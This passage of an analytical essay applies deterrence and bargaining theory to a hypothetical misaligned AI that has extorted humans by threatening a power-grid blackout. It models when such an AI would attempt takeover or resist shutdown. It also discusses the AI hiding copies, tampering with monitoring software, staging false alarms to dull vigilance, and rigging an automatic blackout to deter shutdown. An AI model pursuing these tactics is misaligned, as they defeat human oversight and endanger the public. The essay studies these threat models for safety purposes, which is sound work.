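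The assumption that takeover is certain to succeed doesn't suit an AI that chose to bargain. Suppose takeover succeeds 90% of the time, and a failed attempt costs the AI as much as a successful one and ends in its shutdown. At g = 0.99 and C = 1, an attempt is worth 0.9 × 99 − 1 = 88.1 instead of 98. The highest tolerable risk per step rises from 0.02% to about 0.14%, nearly seven times as much. With an even chance of success, it rises to about 1.07%. By this calculation, halving the chance of success raises the tolerable risk slightly more than raising the cost of a certain takeover from 1 to 50.

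### How much the settlement has to give

Saklakov also assumes that takeover brings the AI nothing except safety. The AI earns 1 per step both under human control and after takeover. This is an odd assumption, because the AI was willing to threaten a power grid to get more computers.

*Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) argues that massive resources or power would promote many open-ended goals further than a moderate amount would. An AI that wants to prove as many theorems as possible, for example, can always use another data centre. The paper is responding to the view that gathering extreme power wouldn't usually serve an AI's goal much better than gathering a moderate amount.

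Let R be the AI's reward per step after a takeover, with 1 still its reward under the settlement. Takeover is then worth −C + gR/(1 − g). Even if the AI is certain that humans will never shut it down, it will keep the settlement only if

R ≤ (1 + C(1 − g))/g.

At g = 0.99, this limit is about 1.02 when takeover has a cost of 1 and about 1.52 when it has a cost of 50. (These figures, too, go beyond Saklakov's paper.) A takeover that is certain to succeed therefore remains attractive unless the settlement already gives the AI about 98% of what it could get by force at the lower cost, or about two thirds at the higher cost. At least if the AI's reward rises in proportion to what it owns, neither figure is encouraging, since humans presumably want to keep more than a third of the world's resources.

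A promise not to shut the AI down removes the AI's defensive reason for a takeover but leaves the greedy one.

R could also be below 1, since the AI may depend on people to keep its hardware running. If its reward fell by half after a takeover, it would tolerate a shutdown risk of about 1.07% per step at C = 1, the same as if takeover had a 50% chance of success. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) models a misaligned and acquisitive superintelligence choosing whether to trade with humans or steal from them, and argues that catastrophe isn't inevitable even when the AI is the stronger party. R could be 0.5 or 500, depending on how useful humans are to the AI at the time, and nobody has a good way to measure that yet.

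The chance of failure matters even more when R is large. Suppose a takeover would multiply the AI's reward by a hundred, and the AI believes the promise of no shutdown. At C = 1, an attempt is worth making if its chance of success is more than about 1%. Raising C to 50 increases this threshold only to 1.5%. To keep such an AI from attempting a takeover, humans would have to make success almost impossible or give the AI far more.

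That calculation assumes the AI values the hundredth data centre as much as the first. In *Risk-Averse AIs*, the research organisation Forethought proposes training AIs that value each additional unit of resources less than the one before. Such an AI would choose $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing, even though the gamble is worth $50 on average. Forethought argues that a relatively small offer could then make cooperation more attractive to the AI than a risky takeover.

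If the AI's reward grew with the square root of its resources, a takeover that multiplied its resources by a hundred would multiply its reward by only ten. If the other assumptions still held, including that the AI believed the promise, it would need more than a 10% chance of success before it attacked, instead of 1%. If its reward stopped growing at some modest amount of resources, humans could give it that amount, and it would have nothing further to gain.

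But somebody would have had to train the AI this way before it became an extortionist. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026) point out in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* that developers can feasibly train an AI to be cautious only in low-stakes gambles, and its caution must then carry over to gambles with astronomically high stakes. They built a benchmark to study whether it does. In a settlement, the gamble would be over control of the world, which humans can't offer the AI as a test.

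Humans who concede more to make the settlement safer can also make takeover easier. Suppose g is 0.99, and the AI would lose 50 by taking over and receive 1.5 per step afterwards. If it believes the promise, restraint is worth 100 and takeover 98.5, so it keeps the settlement. If humans then give it more computers, its reward under the settlement rises from 1 to 1.1 per step. But the AI can also use the computers to prepare for takeover, which reduces the loss from 50 to 30. Restraint is now worth 110 and takeover 118.5, so the AI has a reason to attack even though the settlement gives it more than before.

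A concession that is useful to the AI but useless in a fight wouldn't have this drawback. Humans might be able to run calculations for the AI on machines it can't control, or publish its theorems. Computing power is about the worst concession in this respect, because it is useful for almost anything.

### Why humans would keep their side

Humans have to make a similar comparison with less information. Trusting the AI is better than shutting it down only if the ordinary benefits of peace outweigh the risk that it will attack. Humans don't know R or C, so they have to estimate that risk from their beliefs about both. If they think the AI could get much more by force, or that it would lose little in a takeover, they will expect an attack and prefer to act first. Saklakov concludes that humans may shut down even an aligned AI if they can't see that it is aligned.

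Humans would also have to weigh what they would lose in a shutdown. Saklakov assumes that they lose the AI's help, which is reasonable if the AI is curing diseases or running a factory. The AI in the grid example may not provide any help, so the main downside would be the risk of a blackout.

These losses don't necessarily fall on the people who control the off switch. Salib and Goldstein argue that an AI company gets most of the benefit of replacing a misaligned system, while everyone else shares the risk of retaliation. An AI that shares 40% of its owner's goals is worth much less to the owner than a replacement that shares 80%. So a settlement could be a good deal for the country but a bad one for the company whose computers the AI is using.

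Humans also can't easily check the AI's payoffs. Saklakov cites computer science results showing that some general classes of decision problem can take an impractical amount of computation to solve optimally, and proving that an AI wouldn't gain by attacking could be at least as hard. Those results concern worst cases, so they don't rule out a decent estimate for a particular AI, but the estimate would need to be quite precise. Saklakov suggests, somewhat arbitrarily, ignoring differences of less than 5% to allow for errors. With a believed promise, g at 0.99 and a takeover cost of 1, restraint is worth 100 and takeover 98. The AI is peaceful according to the formulas, but humans using his margin couldn't tell it from an indifferent one. The takeover cost would have to be at least 4 for the gap to reach 5%.

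Humans probably know more about C than about R, because they can influence C. They can guard data centres and keep critical machinery off the network, whereas R depends on what the AI wants and what it could do with a conquered world. But some measures that raise the cost of takeover also make a shutdown easier. Suppose armed guards at the data centres raise C from 1 to 10. If g = 0.99 and takeover brings the AI only safety, the AI would tolerate a shutdown risk about 0.1 percentage points higher in each step. If it thinks the guards are also there to help cut the power, and that they raise the risk by more than this, posting them would make an attack more likely.

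## Can fear of attack cause an attack that neither side wants?

The calculations so far gave each side a fixed estimate of the chance that the other would attack. But that chance may depend on how frightened the other side is, and each side may be frightened because the other is. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) asks whether two rational players could frighten each other into a war this way. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he concludes that they can't if both know the basic risks, but can if they rely on imperfect alarms.

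### The burglar downstairs

Schelling imagines a householder who takes a gun downstairs at night to investigate a noise and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Both would be happy for the burglar to leave quietly. But the burglar may think the householder is about to shoot, or may think the householder expects him to shoot, and so on. Each has a reason to fire first, and that gives the other more reason to do the same.

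Schelling tries to analyse this by putting a probability on every layer of suspicion and combining them, but he gives up because the probability at one layer doesn't determine the probability at the next. Each would be a fresh guess, and people would run out of patience after the first few.

Schelling therefore starts again with payoffs. Peace is worth 1 to each side. A successful surprise attack is worth h, which is less than 1, so neither side wants to attack a peaceful opponent. The victim of a surprise attack gets −h, and both sides get 0 if they attack at the same moment. He then gives each side some chance, P, of attacking even when it shouldn't. It might be irrational, secretly prefer war, or launch an attack by mistake. In the grid settlement, P for the humans might include the chance that a data-centre owner shuts the AI down without asking the government. For the AI, it might include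 the chance that one copy ignores what the other copies agreed to.

A side that holds back gets 1 if the other side does too and −h if the other attacks, which averages (1 − P) − Ph. A side that attacks gets h if the other holds back and 0 if it doesn't, which averages (1 − P)h. Holding back is therefore better as long as

P < 1 − h.

Each side can tolerate any chance of attack below 50% if h is 0.5, but only 10% if h is 0.9.

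Suppose that h is 0.5, that each side has a 20% chance of attacking for no good reason, and that both know all this. A 20% risk of being attacked isn't enough to make the AI attack in self-defence. Humans can work that out, so they have no reason to fear that the AI will attack out of fear. The AI can reason the same way about humans. Thinking further about each other's fears therefore doesn't add to the risk, and each side's chance of attacking stays at 20%.

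If the AI's basic chance of attacking were 60% instead, humans would attack in self-defence. The AI would foresee this and attack too, so war would be certain whether the humans' own basic chance was 20% or zero. In this model, fear either changes nothing or causes a war, and the layers of "he thinks I think" don't affect which happens.

Schelling gets the same result when the players take turns, except that the risks from all remaining turns combine. A 1% chance of an unprovoked attack each month becomes about 10.5% over eleven months. If the limit were 10%, whichever side moved first would attack immediately. However, Schelling's players are rewarded for peace only once, at the end. In an open-ended settlement, every quiet month has some value, so the accumulated risk wouldn't be quite so damaging.

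### What it costs to be late

Schelling assumes that the victim of a surprise attack loses exactly as much as the attacker gains. That seems too mild for a conflict in which one side might lose control of its future and the other might cease to exist. If the victim instead loses some other amount, L, holding back is better as long as

P/(1 − P) < (1 − h)/L.

The left side is the odds of an attack. The right side is the ratio of the losses from two mistakes. A side loses 1 − h if it attacks an opponent who would have kept the peace, and L if it waits and the opponent attacks. If h and L are both 0.9, waiting is better only when the odds are below one to nine, which matches Schelling's 10%. If L is 10, the odds must be below one to a hundred, so a risk of about 1% is enough to justify an attack.

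In the second case, both sides attack at a lower level of suspicion only because they have more to lose if the other strikes first. The payoff from a successful surprise attack is still 0.9, and both sides would still prefer peace.

Daniel Ellsberg, then an economist at the RAND Corporation, called this limit the "critical risk". *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (Ellsberg, 1960) used it to criticise a proposal to put slow, unprotected American missiles in Europe. The Soviet Union could destroy most of them in a surprise attack, so they would do little to deter one. But they would make an American first strike more damaging. The missiles would therefore lower the Soviet critical risk by making it more dangerous to wait, and the American one by making it more attractive to attack.

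Humans could make a similar mistake after the settlement. Suppose they install a cutoff that can disable most of the AI's copies, but only if they use it before the AI gets into the network that controls the cutoff. An AI planning a takeover could disarm the cutoff first, so it would have little to fear. The cutoff would be more frightening to an AI that had meant to keep its promise, because that AI would now lose much more if it waited too long.

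### How alarms let fear build up

A frightened burglar might shoot out of nerves. His fear makes the householder more likely to shoot, which frightens the burglar further. This produces the mutual escalation that Schelling was looking for, but a calculating player doesn't become slightly more likely to attack, because he simply chooses whichever option is better.

Schelling finds two ways rational players could still behave like the nervous ones. A group that votes may do so if its members disagree about how much danger justifies an attack and attendance at the vote depends partly on luck. The chance of a majority for attack then rises gradually with the danger. A cabinet deciding whether to shut down the AI might work like this, as might the AI itself if its copies disagreed and had to decide jointly.

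The other way fear can cause an unwanted attack is through warning systems, which can mistake an attacking plane for a seagull or a seagull for an attacking plane. For a given budget, a side can usually reduce one of these errors only by increasing the other. A side that grows more afraid will accept more false alarms to avoid missing a real attack, which makes it more likely to attack by mistake. Its opponent then has more to fear and lowers its own threshold for an alarm.

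How much mutual fear raises the risk of attack depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other. Suppose each side's chance of attacking is 1% plus half the chance it sees of the other attacking. If humans see a 1% chance that the AI will attack, their own chance rises to 1.5%. The AI's then rises to 1.75%, and both eventually settle at 2%. If each side instead adds nine tenths of the other's chance, they settle at 10%. If each adds all of it, the chances keep rising until one side attacks. Schelling's equations are more complicated, but their results can also either level off or keep rising.

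But a more watchful opponent is also harder to surprise, so attacking it by mistake does the attacker more harm. Schelling notes that this can offset the extra fear and even lead a side to respond more cautiously.

Usually, though, both sides end up worse off than if they had left their thresholds alone, as in a prisoner's dilemma. Each makes itself a little safer by becoming quicker to attack, and neither considers the danger this creates for the other. Agreeing on calmer thresholds would be difficult because a threshold is partly a decision about how to react in a future emergency, and the other side can't inspect that decision. This is one reason Schelling suggests that each side limit its own capacity for surprise attack instead.

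### How much an alarm proves

Suppose humans think there is a 1% chance that the AI will attack this month. Their monitoring would catch 90% of attacks, and it gives a false alarm in 5% of the months when no attack is coming. In 10,000 such months, there would be 100 attacks, 90 of which would set off the alarm, and 495 false alarms. So after an alarm, the chance of an attack is 90 out of 585, or about 15%.

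Most alarms would be false, but humans with a limit of 10% would still have reason to attack. They could correctly conclude that the AI was probably innocent and shut it down anyway.

If they became more nervous and lowered the threshold for an alarm, the monitoring might catch 99% of attacks but give false alarms in 20% of quiet months. The chance of attack after an alarm would then be less than 5%, which is back below the limit. Lower thresholds are therefore most dangerous when the response to an alarm is automatic. People who consider how likely an attack is before responding may come to ignore a system that gives so many false alarms, but they would then be easier to surprise.

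Humans would probably watch for the AI copying itself to unfamiliar machines or trying to get extra permissions. But a routine backup could look much like self-copying, and a badly written program could request permissions it doesn't need. The AI might watch for cancelled passwords, unexpected visitors to its data centres and drops in voltage, all of which have many innocent causes. Humans could reduce the AI's false alarms by announcing maintenance in advance, but they could also use such an announcement to disguise a shutdown.

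The two sides would also have different amounts of time to check whether an attack had begun. A power cut could disable a data centre in less than a second, so an AI with no copies elsewhere might have to react to the first sign of an attack. Humans might have hours if the AI first had to gain control of other systems, or almost no time if it had already done so.

### Six minutes in 1979

On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the North American air defence command, reported a large Soviet missile attack. The warning screens showed 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research group that publishes declassified documents. The Union of Concerned Scientists says the United States put its missile crews on their highest alert, sent bomber crews to their planes, and launched the president's airborne command post without the president. After six minutes, satellite data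 had not confirmed any missiles, and American leaders decided not to retaliate. The apparent cause was a routine test of an overworked computer system.

Checking the satellite data was important because the satellites didn't share the computer's fault. In the example above, suppose humans have a second warning system that is independent of the first but has the same error rates. If both systems sound an alarm, the chance of an attack rises from 15% to 77%. If only the first sounds one, the chance falls to just under 2%, below the 10% limit.

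I suspect two other things helped. American leaders probably didn't think a surprise attack was very likely that morning. If the chance of attack before the alarm was 0.1% rather than 1%, the first alarm alone raised it to less than 2%. The United States could also wait because it had a second-strike capability. If L had been 10, the limit would have been about 1%, and the 2% risk remaining after the satellite reports would still have been a reason to strike.

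The episode also shows how alarm on one side can alarm the other. The Soviet leadership heard about the incident and complained to Washington, according to the National Security Archive. It was reacting only to a report of American alert measures. An AI that monitored the humans' systems might see similar measures as they happened, without knowing that a false alarm had prompted them.

Three more malfunctions set off American early-warning systems within months (Kimball, 2019). The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), dated 6 June, describes computers generating almost the same false data as three days earlier. This time officials did not hold the emergency conference call that had followed the earlier warning, though some bomber crews still started their engines. Experience made people calmer, but an AI planning a takeover could exploit that calm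 by causing a few false alarms first.

An AI might also be able to tamper with the second warning system. The satellites were useful in 1979 because nobody had reason to think that the Soviet Union controlled them. If the AI can get into the monitoring software, a reassuring report from it may mean very little. Humans would need a check that didn't depend on the same network, even one as crude as sending someone to read an electricity meter.

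### When neither side knows what the other wants

Schelling's argument that suspicion adds nothing requires each side to know the other's basic chance of attacking. Neither side would know this after an extortion. *Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) shows that fear can then spread through a chain of reasoning until both sides act on it, even if real aggressors are very rare.

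In the model, two sides decide at the same time whether to build new weapons. In the settlement, these might be hidden copies for the AI and a way for the humans to cut the AI off quickly. If neither side builds, both get 0. If only one builds, it makes a small gain and the other loses d. Building also has a cost, c, which may be money or simply reluctance, and each side knows only its own c.

Suppose d is 10, the gain is 0.08, and each side's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 8. A side whose cost is below 0.08 is a committed aggressor, meaning it will build regardless of what the other does. Each side has a 1% chance of being one. Any other side would prefer that neither built.

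But a side that faces even a 1% chance of losing 10 will build if its own cost is less than about 0.18. The chance of having a cost that low is 2.2%, so each side must allow for that chance that the other will build. Sides with slightly higher costs will then build too, which raises the chance to 3.8%, and then to 5.7%. After fourteen steps it reaches 100%. Each side goes through all these steps in its reasoning before it chooses. Both sides then build for certain, although there is a 98% chance that neither is an aggressor.

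Baliga and Sjöström prove that this happens whenever F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, where F(c) is the chance that a side's cost is c or less. However reluctant a side is, the chance that the other side is less reluctant is then high enough to frighten it into building. If everyone except the 1% of aggressors had a cost between 5 and 8, the reasoning would stop at once, because a 1% chance of losing 10 justifies building only at a cost of about 0.1 or less.

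The result therefore depends on how uncertain each side is about the other. This is bad for the settlement because humans have no clear idea how reluctant the AI is to fight. But the chain of reasoning can't start if one side's preferences are common knowledge. Humans might find it easier than the AI to make theirs known, since they can hold public debates and pass laws. The AI would still have to believe that the debates reflected what the government would really do.

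### Two hawks can make peace

In Fearon's model of a demand, statements that a side could make without giving anything up had almost no effect. Baliga and Sjöström find that such statements can help here, because most sides want to match what the other side does and would benefit from knowing what it plans to do.

Baliga and Sjöström describe an arrangement that works, in which the gentlest and the toughest sides both say they are doves and only those in between say they are hawks. They show that it would fail if every side announced its type honestly. A side that admitted to being a hawk would provoke its opponent into building weapons, so tough sides would do better to pretend to be doves.

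If both sides say "hawk", neither builds. If one says "hawk" and the other says "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the gentle sides hold back and the toughest secretly build. In-between sides say "hawk" and accept a higher chance of an arms race because they are never left unarmed against an armed opponent. The toughest say "dove" to keep their opponents from building. The gentle also say "dove", and accept the risk of meeting a tough opponent as long as such opponents are rare enough. Baliga and Sjöström give Hitler's 1935 naval agreement with Britain as an example of a tough side saying "dove".

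We can work out how much this helps in the example above. Without talking, the two sides always build. If they talk first, there is about a 65% chance that neither does. If the gain from building alone were smaller, so that only one side in a thousand was a committed aggressor, the figure would rise to 86%. If 5% were aggressors, it would fall to 44%, and at 10% this arrangement would no longer work at all. (None of these figures comes from the paper.)

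That makes me doubt that talk alone would help the settlement much. When an AI has just threatened to black out a country, humans have good reason to think there is more than a 10% chance that it is a committed aggressor. The 10% limit isn't exact for this case, because the model gives both sides the same chance of being an aggressor, but it still gives little reason for optimism.

Baliga and Sjöström mention two other limits to what talking can do. If attacking first brings a large advantage, the game is more likely to be a prisoner's dilemma, in which talking doesn't help. Talking also can't fix a faulty warning system, so two sides that fully trust each other's intentions may still have an accident.

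### Better weapons, more fear

*Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk* (Chassang and Padro i Miquel, 2008) finds that even a very small amount of private information can make peace much harder to keep. In their model, two groups repeatedly choose between peace and attack, and the first attack ends the game. If both know exactly what peace is worth, they can keep it as long as neither would gain by attacking a peaceful opponent.

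The authors then let each group form its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the value of peace. Each attacks if its estimate falls below some cutoff. A group whose estimate is exactly at the cutoff can't tell whether the other's is slightly above it or slightly below, so it faces roughly an even chance of attack. For peace to survive, groups must be willing to hold back even at those odds. When the two groups are alike, this requires

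V − F > W − S,

where V is the total value of lasting peace, F is the payoff for a surprise attack, W is the payoff if both attack, and S is the payoff for the victim of a surprise. The left side is what an attacker gives up by breaking a peace that would have lasted. The right side is what a group saves by joining the fight at once rather than suffering the first blow. The condition stays the same even when the errors in the estimates become extremely small.

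If a surprise attack is worth h = 0.9, Schelling's players keep the peace as long as each has less than a 10% chance of attacking. Under Chassang and Padro i Miquel's condition, the same payoffs lead to war, because 1 − 0.9 is less than 0.9. Peace would survive only if the surprise attack were worth less than 0.5. Goldstein's payoffs for keeping or breaking the settlement fall exactly on the boundary between peace and war, because the two differences that the condition compares are both 0.1.

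So more destructive weapons don't always make peace safer. They reduce what an attacker can gain, but they may hurt the victim of a surprise attack even more. The table gives an invented example in which peace is worth 1.

| Weapons | Surprise attack (F) | Both attack (W) | Victim of surprise (S) | 1 − F | W − S | Does peace survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 0.5 | 0 | −0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 | Yes |
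| Moderate | 0.4 | −0.1 | −0.9 | 0.6 | 0.8 | No |
| Ruinous | −4.9 | −5 | −5.1 | 5.9 | 0.1 | Yes |

Moderate weapons make every kind of war, even a successful surprise attack, worse than weak weapons do, yet they cause peace to break down. With ruinous weapons, everyone loses so much in a war that it hardly matters who attacks first. Chassang and Padro i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons seem to have kept the superpowers from fighting each other directly, while semi-automatic weapons seem to have fuelled civil wars in Africa.

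A new weapon would make the AI more dangerous, but it could either discourage or encourage a human attack, depending on when the AI could use it. If the AI found a way to shut down the water supply as well as the power, even after humans had attacked, they would have another reason not to attack. If it found a way to block emergency communications, humans who waited for it to attack might be unable to respond, so they would have more to gain by attacking first.

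Unequal strength can also make an attack driven by fear less likely. When one side is overwhelmingly stronger, it has little to fear from a surprise attack, and the weaker side has little to gain by launching one. But the weaker side must still be able to do enough damage to deter an unprovoked attack. If an AI had no remaining hold on the grid, humans would have no reason to rush to shut it down out of fear, but the AI also couldn't do much to discourage them from shutting it down without fear or hurry.

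A side that expects an attack doesn't always attack first. *The strategy and technology of conflict* (2020) finds that one side's aggression encourages the other's when conflict does little damage and moving first brings a large advantage. Otherwise, a side that expects aggression becomes more likely to back down, as in the game of chicken. A national blackout would do great damage, so humans who expected the AI to attack might offer it more computers instead of trying to shut it down. That would avoid a war, but it would also teach the AI that it can get more computers by looking dangerous.

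## Does an advantage in striking first make a strike likely?

Fear does more harm when a lot depends on who attacks first. If humans would lose almost as much by shutting the AI down as by waiting for its takeover, a false alarm would give them little reason to hurry. Nuclear planners tried to measure the advantage of striking first in order to compare sets of weapons. *Stability* (1958), a top-secret American paper, used a mathematical model of surprise attack and retaliation to judge plans for inspecting missile forces.

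### Going first and going second

Glenn Kent and David Thaler developed a well-known measure at RAND, the research organisation where Ellsberg worked. RAND's *First-Strike Stability*, their 1989 report, calls the nuclear balance stable when neither superpower thinks the other has a motive to strike first. To measure this, analysts estimate what each country would lose by striking first (C1) and by being struck first (C2). They divide C1 by C2 for each country and multiply the two results:

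index = (C1/C2 for one side) × (C1/C2 for the other side).

The index is 1 if striking first is as bad as striking second for both countries. The closer it is to 0, the more at least one of them gains by striking first.

Canavan (2001), in *Analysis of Decisions in Multilateral Engagements*, shows one way to calculate the costs. A country loses something when the enemy destroys its ports and airfields, but Canavan also counts it as a loss when the country fails to destroy the enemy's. Let D be the share of its own assets that a country loses, M the share of the enemy's assets that it leaves standing, and L the weight it puts on harming the enemy compared with protecting itself. Its cost is then

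(D + L × M)/(1 + L).

At peace, D is 0 and M is 1, so a country's loss is L/(1 + L), or about 0.38 if L is 0.6. In one of Canavan's examples, two equally armed countries each lose 0.33 by striking first and 0.74 by striking second. The ratio of these losses is about 0.45 for each country, and multiplying the two ratios gives an index of about 0.20.

In this example, striking first is only 0.05 better than peace, which seems very little to start a nuclear war over. But a country that expects its enemy to strike for that gain compares 0.33 with 0.74 instead of with 0.38, so fear of being attacked gives it about eight times as much reason to strike as the gain alone.

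Canavan then supposes that neither country knows which would get to strike first in a crisis. At even odds, each expects to lose 0.535, which is worse than peace, so both prefer to stay out of the crisis. A country would want to enter one only if it thought it had more than an 88% chance of going first. An AI that can act in seconds might well think its chances are that high against a government that has to meet before acting. Who can strike first is also random in Canavan's model, whereas either party to the grid settlement could choose when to strike.

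A more basic weakness of the index is that it leaves out how bad peace would be. Suppose that, on a scale of harm to humans from 0 to 100, a shutdown rates 60 and a takeover rates 90. If living with the settlement rates 10, humans should attempt a shutdown out of fear only if they think the chance of an imminent takeover is above 62.5%. If living with it rates 50, the threshold drops to 25%, yet the index is the same in both cases.

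### Why size matters less than survival

Suppose two countries each have 100 missiles in silos, with ten warheads on every missile, and a warhead aimed at a silo has an 80% chance of destroying the missile inside. One country fires 20 missiles, aiming two warheads at each enemy silo. Each targeted missile has a 4% chance of surviving both warheads, so the victim has about four missiles left, carrying 40 warheads, while the attacker still has 800 warheads.

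If both countries first cut their arsenals in half, the attacker needs only ten missiles. After the attack, the victim has about 20 warheads left and the attacker has 400. The attacker has the same advantage as before the cut, but faces half the retaliation that might have discouraged the attack.

Now suppose the victim has just 20 missiles, but ten of them are on submarines that the attacker can't find. About 104 of the victim's warheads survive, more than twice as many as when it had 100 missiles in silos. The submarines are stabilising because they guarantee that an attacker will suffer whether it strikes first or second.

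Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988) also concluded, in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, that the types of weapons the United States and the Soviet Union had and the way they based them affected stability more than the total number did. They added that cuts alone might reduce stability. Canavan similarly finds that smaller and less vulnerable forces aren't necessarily more stable, although he assumes that countries with fewer weapons would still want to do as much damage.

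Defences can also weaken a second strike. *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses* (Kent and Thaler, 1990) found that nationwide missile defences generally erode stability. In the example with 100 missiles each, a defence that can stop 50 warheads does little against a first strike of 800, but it stops all 40 that the victim has left to retaliate with. It therefore protects its owner mainly if the owner attacks first. An earlier study by Kent had found that an enemy could overwhelm such protection for less than it cost. Kent writes in *Thinking About America's Defense* that this finding helped persuade American policymakers to put a secure second strike ahead of limiting damage.

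Humans could have the same problem with backup generators. Suppose they buy enough to cope with the patchy blackout that a half-disabled AI could cause, but not with a full attack on the grid. The generators would make it safer for humans to shut down the AI, but would do little to protect them from a takeover. The AI would then have some reason to worry about the generators, even though hospitals need them.

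### What would survive a shutdown or a takeover?

The AI would have a second-strike capability only if some part of it could survive a shutdown and still do serious harm. A copy on a disconnected machine might survive, but it wouldn't deter anyone. An AI that ran in only a few buildings might have no second-strike capability, even if it could black out the whole country before the shutdown.

The humans' position is worse in one respect, because a completely successful takeover would leave them nothing to strike back with. Their second-strike capability would be whatever a takeover failed to reach, such as technicians who can cut the power by hand or a foreign government with its own equipment. The AI might also still need human workers for a while, and they could refuse to repair the machines even after losing control of them.

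The table applies the RAND index to three versions of the settlement. The costs are invented and run from 0 (no loss) to 100 (total loss). For the AI, the cost of going first includes the risk that its takeover fails.

| What survives an attack | Humans: first / second | AI: first / second | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost nothing on either side | 20 / 90 | 40 / 100 | 0.09 |
| AI copies that can still cause a blackout | 60 / 90 | 40 / 60 | 0.44 |
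| Those copies, and human means of stopping the AI | 60 / 70 | 55 / 60 | 0.79 |

In the second row, the surviving copies make a shutdown more harmful to humans and less disastrous for the AI, so both have less reason to strike first. But each side still loses much less by attacking than by waiting to be attacked. Protecting humans' means of stopping the AI reduces this difference for both sides.

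The index looks reassuring in the third row partly because it measures only the advantage of going first. Every number in that row is above 50, so any conflict would be a catastrophe. If humans were confident of acting first, they might reasonably prefer the first row, in which they lose 20 from a shutdown.

The figure of 60 for a shutdown may be too low if the AI has spread widely. In a RAND paper, *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, Vermeer (2025) considers what the United States could do alone and at short notice about an AI that threatens catastrophe and has spread, or is likely to spread, around the world. He examines nuclear explosions in space that might damage electronics on the ground, a shutdown of the global internet, and specialised AI tools that would compete with the rogue AI or hunt it down. He concludes that none is likely to be reliable.

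Vermeer roughly estimates that exposing just a tenth of the world's land to strong enough pulses would take about 150 nuclear explosions. Ordinary buildings might shield much of the equipment inside, and the AI might recover from backups. Other nuclear powers could mistake the explosions for an attack on them. The pulses would also probably damage power grids, so humans who tried this after the settlement might cause the blackout they had handed over computers to avoid.

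An internet shutdown would be difficult because the network has so many alternative routes and owners. Even if it worked, it would only contain the AI, and people would have to find the remaining copies without using the internet to coordinate. Vermeer considers using AI tools against the rogue AI more promising but highly speculative. A tool strong enough to defeat it might need so much independence that humans couldn't control the tool either.

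Vermeer leaves out local measures, such as cutting power to a data centre, as well as attempts to deter or persuade the AI, so his paper has little bearing on an AI that is still in a few known buildings, where a shutdown might be much less damaging. If the AI has already spread, the lack of good options is mildly stabilising in one respect, because humans gain little by striking first with a method that would probably fail whether or not they struck first.

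He recommends that governments plan and coordinate before a crisis, so they can respond together without resorting to drastic measures. Good plans would make a shutdown more likely to succeed, which would worry the AI. They would do more for stability if they also worked after a takeover had begun, because the AI would then gain less by attacking before humans could use them.

Both sides would also have to know whom to strike back at. In an exercise described in RAND's *Infinite Potential*, participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents, and identifying the attacker turned out to be a key need. If someone else caused a blackout and humans retaliated against the AI, they would be striking first by mistake.

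### A blackout that nobody orders

The AI might try to protect itself with a device that automatically blacks out the country if humans shut the AI down. Without such a device, humans might doubt that any surviving copy would bother to cause a blackout, since that wouldn't bring the disabled AI back. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, describes a similar problem for nuclear states, which can't credibly threaten to start a war deliberately if it would destroy them too. An automatic device removes this doubt because it needs no further decision.

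The device would also let the AI react more calmly to alarms. If its retaliation is certain, it doesn't have to strike at the first drop in voltage for fear of losing the chance. However, the device protects the AI only if it deters a shutdown. In Canavan's formula, retaliation reduces the loss from going second because it satisfies a wish to harm the enemy. An AI that wants computers and has no interest in revenge would lose just as much in a shutdown with the device as without it.

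However, the device might mistake a storm or a network fault for a shutdown. If the chance of this is 0.5% a month, the chance of it happening at least once in ten years is about 45%. The AI might be as unhappy about the resulting blackout as everyone else, since humans would probably take it for an attack.

A device like this could provoke the shutdown it was meant to deter. Suppose an unexpected blackout would do humans 100 units of harm, while a planned one would do 40 because they could choose a mild week and prepare the hospitals. Shutting the AI down sets off the blackout but also ends the risk of accidents. Leaving the device in place would do an average of 45 units of harm over the decade, so humans would do better to shut the AI down. If the chance of an accident were 0.1% a month, the average would be about 11, and the device would probably deter them.

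The AI could reduce accidents by making the device wait a few days before acting, which would give the AI time to cancel a false trigger. But humans could use those days to try to disarm the device. The AI also has to tell humans about the device for it to deter them, and the more the AI tells them, the easier the device is to disarm. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union built a partly automatic system called Perimeter to pass on launch orders if an attack killed the leadership. By most accounts, officers in a bunker still had to approve the launch. The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, which limited its value as a deterrent.

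### The option to back down

A large first-strike advantage doesn't have to lead to a strike. Powell (1989), in *Crisis Stability in the Nuclear Age*, studied games that are completely stable even though each side would rather strike first than be struck first. He concluded that stability depends on several factors acting together and that analysts had focused too narrowly on the first-strike advantage.

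The option to back down can prevent a strike even when striking first has an advantage. Suppose that a side loses 80 if it strikes first, 100 if it is struck first, and nothing if there is peace. If it can only wait or attack, it should attack once it thinks the chance of being attacked is above 80%. Now suppose that either side can also back down, which means losing 20 but ensuring that the other side won't attack it. Attacking is then never the best choice, however likely a side thinks it is to be attacked, because losing 20 is better than losing 80. The other side can work this out, so it has no reason to fear an attack. Neither side attacks or has to back down, even though striking first is still 20 better than being struck first.

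The option to back down can prevent a first strike only if a side would lose less by backing down than by striking first successfully. If backing down means losing 95 and a successful first strike means losing 80, a side that is sure it is about to be attacked will prefer to strike first, whether or not it has the option to back down.

Whether humans can back down depends on what the AI demands. They could survive giving it another data centre. If it demanded the off-switch, agreeing might mean giving up control permanently, and even a very damaging shutdown could seem better than that. The AI has the same difficulty if its only way to back down is to let humans switch it off. Both sides would be safer if the AI could make a smaller concession, such as returning some of the computers.

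Backing down also has to end the danger, and the AI couldn't count on that if it gave up its access to the grid. A concession has to be quick enough too, so a government that needs a week to approve one can't use it to respond to an alarm that leaves only minutes to decide.

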